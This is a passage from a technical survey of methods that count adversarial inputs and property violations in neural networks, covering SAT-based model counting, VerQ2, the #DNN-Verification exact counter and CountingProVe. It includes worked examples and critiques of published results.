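label = (h >= 2);
```

The original input is x = y = 1, with label 0. x and y may each change by at most 1, so both range from 0 to 2.

CBMC first removes the loops and branches. It copies out the body of each loop a fixed number of times, which is why its method is called bounded model checking. This skips none of a network's computation, because the loops over layers and weights always run the same number of times. CBMC replaces the "if" with an equation for a new variable, which equals 0 when h is negative and h otherwise.

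CBMC then replaces each number with its bits and each operation with a circuit. Adding two bits and a carry takes 14 clauses and two helper variables, one for the sum and one for the new carry. A 32-bit addition takes up to 448 clauses and 64 helper variables.

Finally, the counter counts the settings of the input bits that lead to label 1, ignoring the helper variables. Here x has the bits x₁x₀ and y has y₁y₀, and within the allowed range the whole program reduces to

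x₁ OR (x₀ AND NOT y₁ AND NOT y₀)

This holds for all three inputs with x = 2 and for x = 1, y = 0, so the adversarial count is 4 out of 9.

CBMC does not find this short form by itself, and its formulas grow quickly. A layer with 100 inputs and 100 units needs 10,000 multiplications. With 8-bit weights, each multiplication can take eight 32-bit additions, so the layer could need up to 36 million clauses before simplification. By contrast, a binarized neuron only has to count how many of its inputs agree with its weights.

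### Decision trees with 10^272 inputs

Usman and colleagues' largest counts are for a decision tree, a model that checks one pixel at a time until it reaches a label. They trained one on MNIST digits, picked one image of each digit at random, and let every pixel change by up to one grey level. The table compares the counted share of the resulting images that the tree labels correctly with the share in 10,000 random samples.

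| Digit | Images in the perturbation set | Correct, by counting | Correct, by sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 × 10^270 | 66.67% | 67.05% |
| 1 | 9.6 × 10^247 | 32.81% | 32.66% |
| 2 | 3.5 × 10^258 | 25.00% | 25.30% |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10^272 | 99.99% | 93.62% |
| 4 | 3.4 × 10^264 | 99.99% | 63.58% |
| 5 | 4.0 × 10^259 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 6 | 1.0 × 10^258 | 50.00% | 50.21% |
| 7 | 1.2 × 10^262 | 99.99% | 100% |
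| 8 | 1.0 × 10^267 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 9 | 1.8 × 10^253 | 37.50% | 38.12% |

These sets are far too large to enumerate, but it is easy to count the images in them that a single decision tree classifies correctly. Each leaf allows a range of values for each pixel, so the number of images that reach it is a product of 784 small numbers. Adding these products over the leaves with the right label gives the exact count without a solver. The size of the set is also a product, which for the digit 1 is 2^716 × 3^68. This fits an image with 716 pixels that are fully black or white, and so can change in only one direction, and 68 that can change in both.

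The simple fractions in the table suggest that the label depends on only a few pixels near a switching point. If one grey pixel determines the label, and two of its three values keep it unchanged, the share of inputs that keep the label is 2/3. The 32.81% for the digit 1 is 21/64.

The counts for 3 and 4 contradict the samples. If 99.99% of the images had the correct label, 10,000 random ones would contain about one error, not 638 or 3,642. For the other digits, the counts and samples agree to within a percentage point, so the sampling method seems sound and the two counts are probably wrong. Usman and colleagues also argue that sampling makes the network look too robust on 5, 7 and 8, because the counts reveal rare adversarial images that the samples missed. But exactly 99.99% for five images looks more like a rounding convention than a measurement, and the published totals and correct counts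 for 5, 7 and 8 are the same to three digits. Counting the tree leaf by leaf would show whether the counts for 3 and 4 are wrong and whether those rare adversarial images exist.

QuantifyML's general translation through C is slower than a translation made for decision trees. *A Study of the Learnability of Relational Properties* (2019) had encoded trees as clauses without helper variables, in a formula whose size is proportional to the tree. QuantifyML and the 2019 tool gave identical counts, but with the exact counter projMC, QuantifyML took longer on every problem and timed out on three more.

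### Networks: 16 bits, or five numbers

Usman and colleagues also trained trees and networks to recognize properties of small graphs, such as being a preorder. A four-node graph is a 16-bit input, with one bit for each possible link, including links from a node to itself. The graph is a preorder if every node links to itself and, whenever A links to B and B links to C, A also links to C. A decision tree for this property scored 100% on test data, but exact counting over all 65,536 graphs gave it a precision of 15%. The tree accepts all 355 preorders, and the published precision implies that it also accepts about 2,000 other graphs.

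Trying every 16-bit input takes less than a tenth of a second at a million inputs per second. Both the exact and the approximate counters timed out on networks that take five-node graphs, encoded in 25 bits, as input, although trying every input would take about 34 seconds at that rate.

Enumeration was infeasible in only one case, a small four-layer network trained to imitate ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones on how to avoid collisions. Usman and colleagues used ApproxMC to estimate how many inputs satisfy and how many violate each of nine safety properties. Eight properties took between 14 and 68 minutes, and for the ninth, one of the two counts did not finish within the 5,000-second limit.

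For the first property, all 228 relevant test inputs were safe, but according to the counts, only 73.56% of the region was safe. If each count is off by up to a factor of 1.8, ApproxMC's usual tolerance, the true share could be anywhere from 46% to 90%. For another property, the test set had no relevant inputs, and counting showed that the network never satisfies it.

The fraction also depends on how the program stores its inputs. Each ACAS Xu input consists of five numbers, and the region for the first property contains 3.4 × 10^94 possible inputs, which requires 64 bits per number. If these are floating-point numbers, tiny values dominate the count, because 99% of the floating-point numbers between 0 and 1 are smaller than a thousandth. The violation rate would then differ from the unsafe share of the region's volume and from the chance of a violation in flight.

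The results for the fifth property are inconsistent, because the test set contains a violation but the count of violations is zero. The C program may compute slightly differently from the original network, or the two checks may cover different regions. The accuracy of a count through program code depends on how closely the code reproduces the network.

Usman and colleagues could not get a count for any network for MNIST images, even after replacing floating-point weights with integers. Fixing 10% of the pixels halved the number of variables and clauses, but the counters still did not finish.

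### One path at a time

CBMC writes one formula for the whole program, while symbolic execution follows each path separately and collects the input conditions that lead to it. *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) applied this method to ReLU networks, where each hidden unit is an "if" and a path is a pattern of units that are on or off. To get a total, a program counts the inputs on each path and adds the results. *MCPA* (2019) calls this probabilistic symbolic execution and reports that exact counts had proved intractable in practice, so research had moved to approximate ones.

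The network from the previous example has two feasible paths. When 2x − y is at most 0, the hidden unit is off. Four inputs take this path, and all keep label 0. The other five inputs turn the unit on, and four of them change label because 2x − y is at least 2. The total is again 0 + 4 = 4. No input is counted twice, because each input follows exactly one path.

Downing, Eiers and colleagues built this into VerQ2, which they believe is the first counting verifier for quantized networks with more than one bit. They presented it in *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks* at a conference in December 2024, but Downing had already described a working version in *Quantitative Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2023).

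VerQ2 stores every number as an integer. With four bits after the point, 2.75 becomes 44 and 0.3125 becomes 5. Their product, 220, is in units of 1/256, so the network has to round it to units of 1/16. Since 220/16 = 13.75, the result is 14, or 0.875. In the constraints, the tool uses a new integer n for the rounded value of a sum s and requires

16n − 8 ≤ s < 16n + 8

Each s allows exactly one n, so these helpers do not inflate the count.

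A hidden unit has three outcomes instead of two, because a sum above the largest number the format can represent is cut off at that number. With two hidden layers of 15 units and two outputs, there are up to 3^32 paths, about 1.9 × 10^15. Most are impossible within a small region, and VerQ2 drops a path as soon as Z3, a general constraint solver, proves that no allowed input can follow it. If Z3 cannot decide, VerQ2 keeps the path. Keeping it takes time but does not affect the count.

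Two shortcuts save calls to Z3. First, VerQ2 tracks the sign of each value. If a unit adds up only positive terms, it must be on, so VerQ2 doesn't need to call Z3. Second, it keeps one example input for each path. At the next unit, this input must take one of the three branches, which proves that branch possible without a call. Together they made VerQ2 1.43 times faster on networks that detect Parkinson's disease from voice recordings, but only 1.13 times faster on networks for breast cancer.

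At the end of a path, VerQ2 still has to count the inputs. Two programs that count whole-number points in a region bounded by linear conditions, Barvinok and LattE, failed on simple paths after an hour, probably because each rounded unit adds a variable and their algorithm is efficient only for a fixed number of variables. Downing and colleagues therefore used Z3 to list the misclassified inputs one by one. This has the same weakness as listing attacks with a SAT solver.

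### What VerQ2 could count

The networks for Parkinson's disease have 22 inputs and one to three hidden layers with 15 to 70 hidden units in total, so they have at most about 2,100 parameters. They use eight-bit numbers with four bits after the binary point. Downing and colleagues ran ten tests on each of 16 networks. In each test, 11 inputs could change by up to 0.2, and VerQ2 had a 30-minute time limit. They report the sizes of three perturbation sets, which range from 3.0 to 3.9 billion members.

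| Result | Tests | Average time, VerQ2 | Estimated time to try all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, no misclassified input | 114 | 56 seconds | 22 hours |
| Exact, some misclassified inputs | 5 | 74 seconds | 25 hours |
| Only a lower bound on the adversarial count | 41 | 18 minutes | 25 hours |

VerQ2 is over a thousand times faster than enumeration when it finishes, but the enumeration times in the last column work out to only about 40,000 inputs per second. At a million per second, which is plausible for networks this small, trying every input would take about an hour. VerQ2 would still be clearly faster on the first two rows, but on the third, enumeration would give the exact count that VerQ2 could not.

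Most of the exact results are also zeros, and VerQ2 produced an exact non-zero count in only five of 160 tests. A yes/no verifier could have found the zeros, and such verifiers already exist for quantized networks. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), for example, presents one that uses integer programming and always gives the right answer if it finishes.

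VerQ2 found that exactly 374 of the 2,951,578,112 inputs in one set were misclassified, about one in eight million, a count that sampling would struggle to provide. In the 41 unfinished tests, the problem was too many adversarial inputs. Downing and colleagues compared VerQ2 with their own version of PROVERO, the sampling tool described earlier. PROVERO's upper bound on the correct share was lower than VerQ2's by 5.6 percentage points on average. In a set of three billion, that is about 170 million misclassified inputs missing from VerQ2's list. In one of the unfinished tests, VerQ2 had listed 10,179. Downing and colleagues describe the gap as small, but the sampled bound is far more useful to anyone who wants a count.

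Counts over even small regions can help to compare networks. For one patient, Downing and colleagues let two of the 22 inputs each take any of 33 values, giving 1,089 combinations. Network A misclassified 12 of them and network B 273. But over 11 such regions, B was right on 95.4% of the inputs on average and A on 90.4%. In their worst regions, B was right on 75% and A on 43%. Checking every input in a region this size takes about a millisecond, so this comparison does not need VerQ2.

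### Counting over bit-vectors

Counting through program code has the advantage of including rounding. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* points out that most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, and that ignoring rounding in low-bit networks has led to wrong conclusions. VerQ2's count holds for the 8-bit network itself, provided that the device rounds and cuts off large values as the constraints specify. However, this approach is limited to smaller networks. NPAQ estimated counts for binarized networks with about 50,000 parameters, more than 20 times as many as VerQ2's largest network for Parkinson's disease.

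A newer tool, *CSB* (Shaw and Meel, 2026), may make part of this route easier. It counts solutions of formulas over bit-vectors, which are numbers with a fixed number of bits, by translating the formulas into clauses and passing them to Ganak for exact counts or ApproxMC for estimates. It gives every helper variable an "if and only if" definition and turns off the usual simplifications because some might change the number of solutions. CSB exactly counted the solutions of 640 of 661 problems from fields such as cryptography and software verification. An earlier approximate counter for bit-vectors solved 111.

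A quantized network can also be written as a formula over bit-vectors, so CSB could in principle count its adversarial examples directly. There seem to be no published results for networks yet, and the multiplications would remain a problem. CSB translates a product of two 8-bit numbers into 64 partial products and further circuits that add them up. Constant weights would simplify this, but a layer with 10,000 weights would still produce a very large formula.

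## From 2023: exact counts for ReLU networks by splitting the input region

The exact counter in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, by Marzari and colleagues, works on the network directly. Earlier exact counters first translate the network into another form, such as clauses, a diagram or the paths of a program. The new method splits the input region into boxes until the network is either right on every point in a box or wrong on every point, then adds up the sizes of the boxes where it is wrong. An ordinary yes/no verifier checks each box, so the method works on ReLU networks with real-valued weights.

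Their worked example has two inputs x and y between 0 and 1:

h₁ = max(0, 5x − y)

h₂ = max(0, 3y − x)

output = 3h₂ − h₁

A negative output violates the property. Checking the cases for h₁ and h₂ shows that the output is negative exactly when y is less than 0.8x. On a grid with two decimals, 4,080 of the 10,201 points violate it, or 40.0%.

The same network illustrates why Marzari and colleagues object to binarizing a network before counting. If we keep only the sign of each weight and make each hidden unit output +1 or −1, the network's output is negative whenever y is less than x. This happens at 5,050 points (49.5%), so binarizing turns 970 safe points into violations.

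The weights in the published drawing therefore do not produce the 8,951 violations (87.7%) that Marzari and colleagues report for this example. That count equals 10,201 minus 1,250, the number of points in a 25 × 50 box, so it probably comes from a schematic diagram with a single safe box.

### Two questions per box

The counter starts with the whole region as one box and follows three steps:

1. It calls the verifier to look for a violation in the box. If there is none, the box adds nothing to the count.
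2. Otherwise it calls the verifier again to look for a safe point. If there is none, the box adds all its points to the count.
3. If the box contains both, the counter halves it along one input and repeats the steps on each half.

For the example network, halving along x and y in turn gives these results:

| Halvings | Mixed boxes left | Points proven safe | Points proven unsafe | Violation rate lies between |
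|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% and 100% |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0% and 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 2,550 | 0 | 0% and 75.0% |
| 3 | 5 | 2,550 | 1,275 | 12.5% and 75.0% |
| 4 | 7 | 3,825 | 1,925 | 18.9% and 62.5% |

The counter continues until no mixed boxes remain, when the two bounds meet at 40.0%. Stopping it early still gives a proven range.

The simplest way to check a whole box at once is interval arithmetic. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the basis of its tool ProVe. Take the box with x from 0.76 to 1 and y from 0 to 0.5. There, 5x − y is at least 3.3 and 3y − x is at most 0.74. The output is therefore at most 3 × 0.74 − 3.3 = −1.08, and this one calculation proves that all 1,275 points in the box violate the property.

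In deeper networks these ranges quickly become too wide to decide anything, so a verifier has to do more work. The exact counter needs a verifier that always reaches the right answer. Marzari and colleagues note that an incomplete one can make the count too high.

### The cost lies along the boundary

Large boxes far from the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs take few calls, however many violations they contain. Nearly all the computation goes into the mixed boxes, which lie along the boundary. By contrast, listing attacks one at a time with a SAT solver takes more calls as the number of attacks grows.

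The number of verifier calls also depends on the direction of the boundary. If the output depended only on whether x is greater than 0.5, halving the region once along x would settle every point, even with a hundred other inputs. The slanted boundary in the example takes an estimated 1,500 or so verifier calls, while trying every point takes 10,201 runs of the network.

The number of inputs matters most. With N values for each of n inputs, the grid has N^n points, and a boundary that depends on all the inputs passes through very roughly N^(n−1) of them. The table is for three decimals (1,001 values per input) and, as before, a million network runs per second.

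| Inputs | Grid points | Smallest boxes along the boundary | Time to try every point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,002,001 | about 10^3 | 1 second |
| 5 | 1.0 × 10^15 | about 10^12 | 32 years |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10^30 | about 10^27 | 3 × 10^16 years |

Splitting reduces the number of checks by a factor of about a thousand here, whatever the number of inputs. It is faster than enumeration only if a verifier call takes less time than several hundred runs of the network. That threshold is lower still once the calls on larger boxes are included. Splitting can save even less on images, because they have hundreds of pixels and each pixel has only a few allowed values.

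### Three hours for two inputs

Marzari and colleagues tested the exact counter on seven networks generated from random seeds, each with two hidden layers of 32 units, and on networks for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system. The counter used a branch-and-bound verifier from 2018 and had a time limit of 24 hours. The last two columns give the results of CountingProVe, the approximate method described below.

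| Network | Exact violation rate | Time | CountingProVe's interval | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs | 20.78% | 234 min | 19.7% to 22.6% | 42 min |
| 2 inputs | 55.22% | 196 min | 54.13% to 57.5% | 34 min |
| 2 inputs | 68.05% | 210 min | 66.21% to 69.1% | 45 min |
| 5 inputs | unfinished | 24 h | 8.42% to 13.2% | 122 min |
| 5 inputs | unfinished | 24 h | 48.59% to 52.22% | 124 min |
| 5 inputs | unfinished | 24 h | 91.73% to 96.23% | 121 min |
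| 10 inputs | unfinished | 24 h | 74.25% to 77.23% | 300 min |
| ACAS Xu 2.7 (5 inputs) | unfinished | 24 h | 2.35% to 5.22% | 240 min |

The three exact counts took similar amounts of time although the violation rates range from 21% to 68%, as one would expect if the boundary determines the running time.

Enumeration would have been far faster on all three networks that the counter finished. It takes about a second at three decimals, the precision Marzari and colleagues use in their main experiments. At five decimals, trying all 10^10 points would take 2.8 hours, still a little less than the exact counter needed. If the boundaries are about as long as a straight line across the square, the counter made about 16,000 calls, each taking a little under a second.

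The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, five outputs and six hidden layers of 50 units. The property requires that "clear of conflict" not get the highest score when an intruder is far away and much slower than the drone. It fails on 34 of the 45 networks, and the exact counter did not finish on any of them.

### CountingProVe

CountingProVe avoids most of the splitting by following only one half of each split. It first tries an exact count for a fraction of a second. If that fails, it samples random inputs and splits the box along one input at the median of the violations it finds, so that each half contains about half of them. It then keeps one half at random and tries the exact count again. Once the box is small enough to count exactly, after s splits, CountingProVe multiplies the number of violations in it by 2^(s−β), where β is a small safety margin, and divides by the size of the whole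 region.

In the example network, violations make up 40% of the square, and the median of their x values is 0.71. If a poor sample puts the split at 0.6 instead, the violations in the left part cover 14.4% of the square and those in the right part cover 25.6%. Doubling the share in the part chosen by the coin flip gives an estimate of either 28.8% or 51.2%. Each estimate is wrong, but they average to the correct 40%.

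Before the margin, the average estimate equals the true rate however bad the splits are, because each violation survives s coin flips with probability 2^−s and counts 2^s times if it survives. The margin then lowers the average to 2^−β times the true rate.

By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds c times its average with probability at most 1/c. An estimate exceeds the true rate only if it exceeds 2^β times its own average, which has probability at most 2^−β. For β = 0.02 this bound is 98.6%, so a single estimate gives almost no guarantee. But CountingProVe makes t = 350 independent estimates and keeps the smallest, which is too high only if all 350 are. The probability of that is at most 2^(−0.02 × 350) = 2^−7, or 0.8%, so the smallest estimate is a lower bound on the violation rate with 99.2% confidence.

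For an upper bound, CountingProVe does the same with the safe points and subtracts the result from 100%. Marzari and colleagues report at least 99% confidence in the whole interval, but their proof supports only 98.4% because either bound can be wrong.

The margin also sets a minimum width. With perfect splits and a true rate of v, the interval runs from 2^−β × v to 1 − 2^−β × (1 − v). Its width is 1 − 2^−β, whatever v is. Their tests on the two-input network with an exact rate of 55.22% show this clearly:

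| β | Estimates (t) | Width with perfect splits | Reported interval | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 350 | 1.4 points | 54.13% to 57.5% | 34 min |
| 0.1 | 70 | 6.7 points | 51.36% to 59.17% | 8 min |
| 1.5 | 5 | 64.6 points | 19.39% to 84.35% | 32 s |

The rest of the interval's width comes from imperfect medians. With 500,000 violations per split instead of 1.5 million, the interval at β = 0.02 widened from 3.4 to 13.8 points.

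Because its intervals are at least 1.4 percentage points wide, the method is nearly useless for rare violations. Corsi and colleagues report that it works poorly when the violation rate is below about 1%, and they use an exact tool there instead. For ACAS Xu network 3.3, the verifier α,β-CROWN proved in 74 seconds that the network never violates the property, while CountingProVe took four hours to place the violation rate between 0% and 2.54%.

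Plain random sampling is also better for common violations. The 26,500 random inputs mentioned earlier give an interval two percentage points wide with 99% confidence and take a fraction of a second on networks of this size. CountingProVe looks for 1.5 million violations before each split just to place the median. A uniform sample of 1.5 million inputs from the whole region would estimate the violation rate to within about 0.13 percentage points. None of the published experiments shows a case where CountingProVe is the better choice.

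### The 23,547 violations

For ACAS Xu network 2.7, the lower bound is 2.35%. Marzari and colleagues write that this means at least 23,547 violating points on a grid with three decimals, whereas a verifier returns a single counterexample.

The published number is 2.35% of 1,002,001, the size of a grid with two inputs, but ACAS Xu has five. If each input had 1,001 values, the grid would have about 10^15 points and the bound would be about 24 trillion violations. The true grid is smaller because the property restricts the distance and the two speeds to parts of their ranges, but the two unrestricted angles alone give about a million combinations. The published number is therefore too low by a very large factor, and the percentage is safer to quote.

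### Faster bounds and maps of unsafe regions

Later work mostly tries to settle larger boxes with less computation. *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing* (Marzari and others, 2023) combines tighter bounds with parallel computing. The tighter bounds track how each unit depends on the inputs. Suppose two hidden units both equal x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the output subtracts one from the other. The output is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the units as unrelated and gives a range from −1 to 1. Bounds that are linear in x give 0. The boxes are independent, so a graphics processor can check many at once.

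*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2024), by largely the same group, presents ε-ProVe, a method that lists the safe regions instead of computing a count. It gives up certainty for speed. It runs the network on random inputs from a box and uses the lowest and highest outputs as bounds. If 4,603 random inputs all give safe outputs, one can be 99% confident that at least 99.9% of the box is safe. A box listed as safe may therefore still contain a few violations.

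David Boetius, Stefan Leue and Tobias Sutter returned to guaranteed bounds in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024). Their program splits the region and keeps a proven lower and upper bound on the probability of a violation, as in the last column of the halving table. It can stop as soon as the bounds are tight enough to settle the question. They report that it cuts solving times on several benchmarks from tens of minutes to tens of seconds. It also accepts non-uniform input distributions, which removes one of the main weaknesses of a plain count.

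### Counting in reinforcement learning

Corsi and colleagues applied region splitting to agents trained by trial and error. In their simpler task, an agent must cross a grid to reach a target without hitting obstacles. Its network has eight inputs, but four are on/off obstacle sensors, and the noise affects only the agent's two position readings. An exact or nearly exact count is therefore much easier than it would be if all eight inputs could vary freely. ProVe splits boxes as the exact counter does, but it stops at a set precision, so it may slightly overestimate the unsafe area.

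In tests, 25 agents ran for 500 episodes each, about 120,000 actions per agent, without a collision. ProVe still found that the agents moved towards a detected obstacle on 0.05% to 0.09% of the inputs it considered. When the agents started near these inputs, they collided in 1.1% to 2.1% of runs.

Corsi and colleagues conclude that formal verification finds violations that extensive random testing misses. Their testing found no violations in 120,000 actions, but 60 to 108 would be expected if those actions had been uniform samples from the same region. More likely, the agents rarely visit the violating inputs, so the exact violation rate is a poor guide to how often an agent will crash. The list of violations is more useful because it shows where to start the tests.

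The second task, a wheeled robot with 17 inputs that navigates without a map, gave a stronger result. Violation rates were between 0.8% and 2.8%, and starting near violations raised the collision rate from 1–2% to 17–23%. Starting other agents near the first agent's violations did not raise their collision rates. Violations are therefore specific to each network, and a count for one is a poor guide to the count for another trained in the same way.

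One agent's unsafe regions also moved during training, with violations in different parts of the grid in snapshots taken 20 updates apart. This complicates the suggestion to reduce the count during training, because removing one unsafe region may create another elsewhere.

Larger networks had higher rates. In the navigation task, the average rose from 1.69% for two layers of 32 units to 4.59% for six layers of 256. Corsi and colleagues recommend small networks for safety-critical tasks. However, each average covers only four networks, and the rates of the smallest networks vary by 1.35 points around their average, so only the largest size has a clearly different rate from the others.

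### What current verifiers could add

The exact counter can use any complete verifier, so it should benefit from the large progress on the yes/no question. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), finding violations in 1,182 and proving the property for 1,982. The benchmarks range from networks with two inputs to an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The 186 ACAS Xu problems had a total time budget of six hours, an average of less than two minutes each.

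Even the yes/no question is still hard in some cases. With a limit of 1,000 seconds, α,β-CROWN timed out on 5% of 60,000 problems across six networks trained to be provably robust, and on 14% of those for the worst network.

No one seems to have published a rerun of the 2023 exact counter with one of the competition's current verifiers. A rerun would probably finish the two-input networks in seconds, but enumeration already does that. With five inputs at three decimal places, a program that settled a million boxes per second would need at least 12 days for the 10^12 smallest boxes along the boundary, which might be feasible on several graphics processors. With ten inputs, the same program would need more than 10^13 years.

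NNV, one of the competing tools, can avoid halving boxes. Ladner and colleagues describe how it can construct the complete set of counterexamples by following the pieces on which a ReLU network is linear. In the example network, the part of the square where h₂ is off is a triangle with an area of 1/6, and every point in it except the corner at (0, 0) violates the property. Where both units are on, the violations cover an area of 7/30. The total is exactly 2/5, computed from two pieces instead of hundreds of boxes. But the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of units, and with many inputs even one piece is hard to measure because computing volumes is #P-hard.

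### Which network and which grid?

An exact count holds only for a particular grid and a particular way of computing the network. Marzari and colleagues consider the finest grid a machine can represent good enough in practice.

That is true of fractions on an evenly spaced grid. The example network's violation rate is 39.7% on a grid with one decimal place and 40.0% on a grid with two or three.

But the finest grid a floating-point machine can represent is not evenly spaced. Over all pairs of 32-bit floating-point numbers between 0 and 1, y is less than 0.8x in about 50% of cases, compared with 40% on a fine, evenly spaced grid. The choice of grid therefore changes the fraction by about ten points for the same network and region.

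Marzari and colleagues tested three grids, but measured only the width of CountingProVe's interval on ACAS Xu. It was 64.8 points with one decimal place, 2.8 with three and 2.2 with five. A very coarse grid therefore gives poor estimates, but they did not compare the true rates on the three grids.

They also argue that a verifier for continuous inputs would make the grid unnecessary. But without the grid, some boxes along a slanted boundary would stay mixed however often the program halved them, so the exact counter would never finish and would only produce ever tighter bounds on a volume. Corsi and colleagues, who include two of the 2023 authors, therefore describe the answer for continuous inputs as a portion of the input space.

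Rounding also creates a difference between the mathematical network and the program that runs it. Manino and colleagues give an example with SoftSign, s/(|s| + 1), which some networks use in place of max(0, s). Its value should never fall as s increases, but in 32-bit arithmetic it is 0.9375 for s = 15 and about 0.93749994 for a slightly larger s.

In the example network, 20 grid points other than (0, 0) lie exactly on the line y = 0.8x. Their true output is 0, so they are safe, but a tiny rounding error can make the computed output negative. Depending on the order of the additions, the deployed program may have from 4,080 to 4,100 violations. The competition had the same problem. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that met the conditions only within a tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct, as Ladner and colleagues point out. Since 2026, a near miss of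 up to 10^−4 in the output still earns points but no longer counts as proof against a tool that gave the opposite answer.

For ordinary networks, rounding affects a count less than it affects a yes/no proof. A single point misjudged because of rounding overturns a proof that no violation exists, but it changes a count of 4,080 by only one. A count of zero is as easily overturned as the proof.

A network can be built to deceive verifiers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) constructs networks that behave normally in exact arithmetic but misclassify almost everything under a certain numerical precision or order of operations. Every verifier tested failed to detect some of these networks. Such a verifier could give an exact count of zero for a network that gets nearly every input wrong once deployed.

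Verifying the program code itself would close this gap, but the tools are not ready. Manino and colleagues ran eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code, and on average the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11% and a wrong one on 3%. Fixed-point networks are easier because their rounding rules can be written into the constraints. For floating-point networks, enumeration and random sampling have an advantage over region splitting because they run the deployed program on actual inputs, so their results include its rounding errors.
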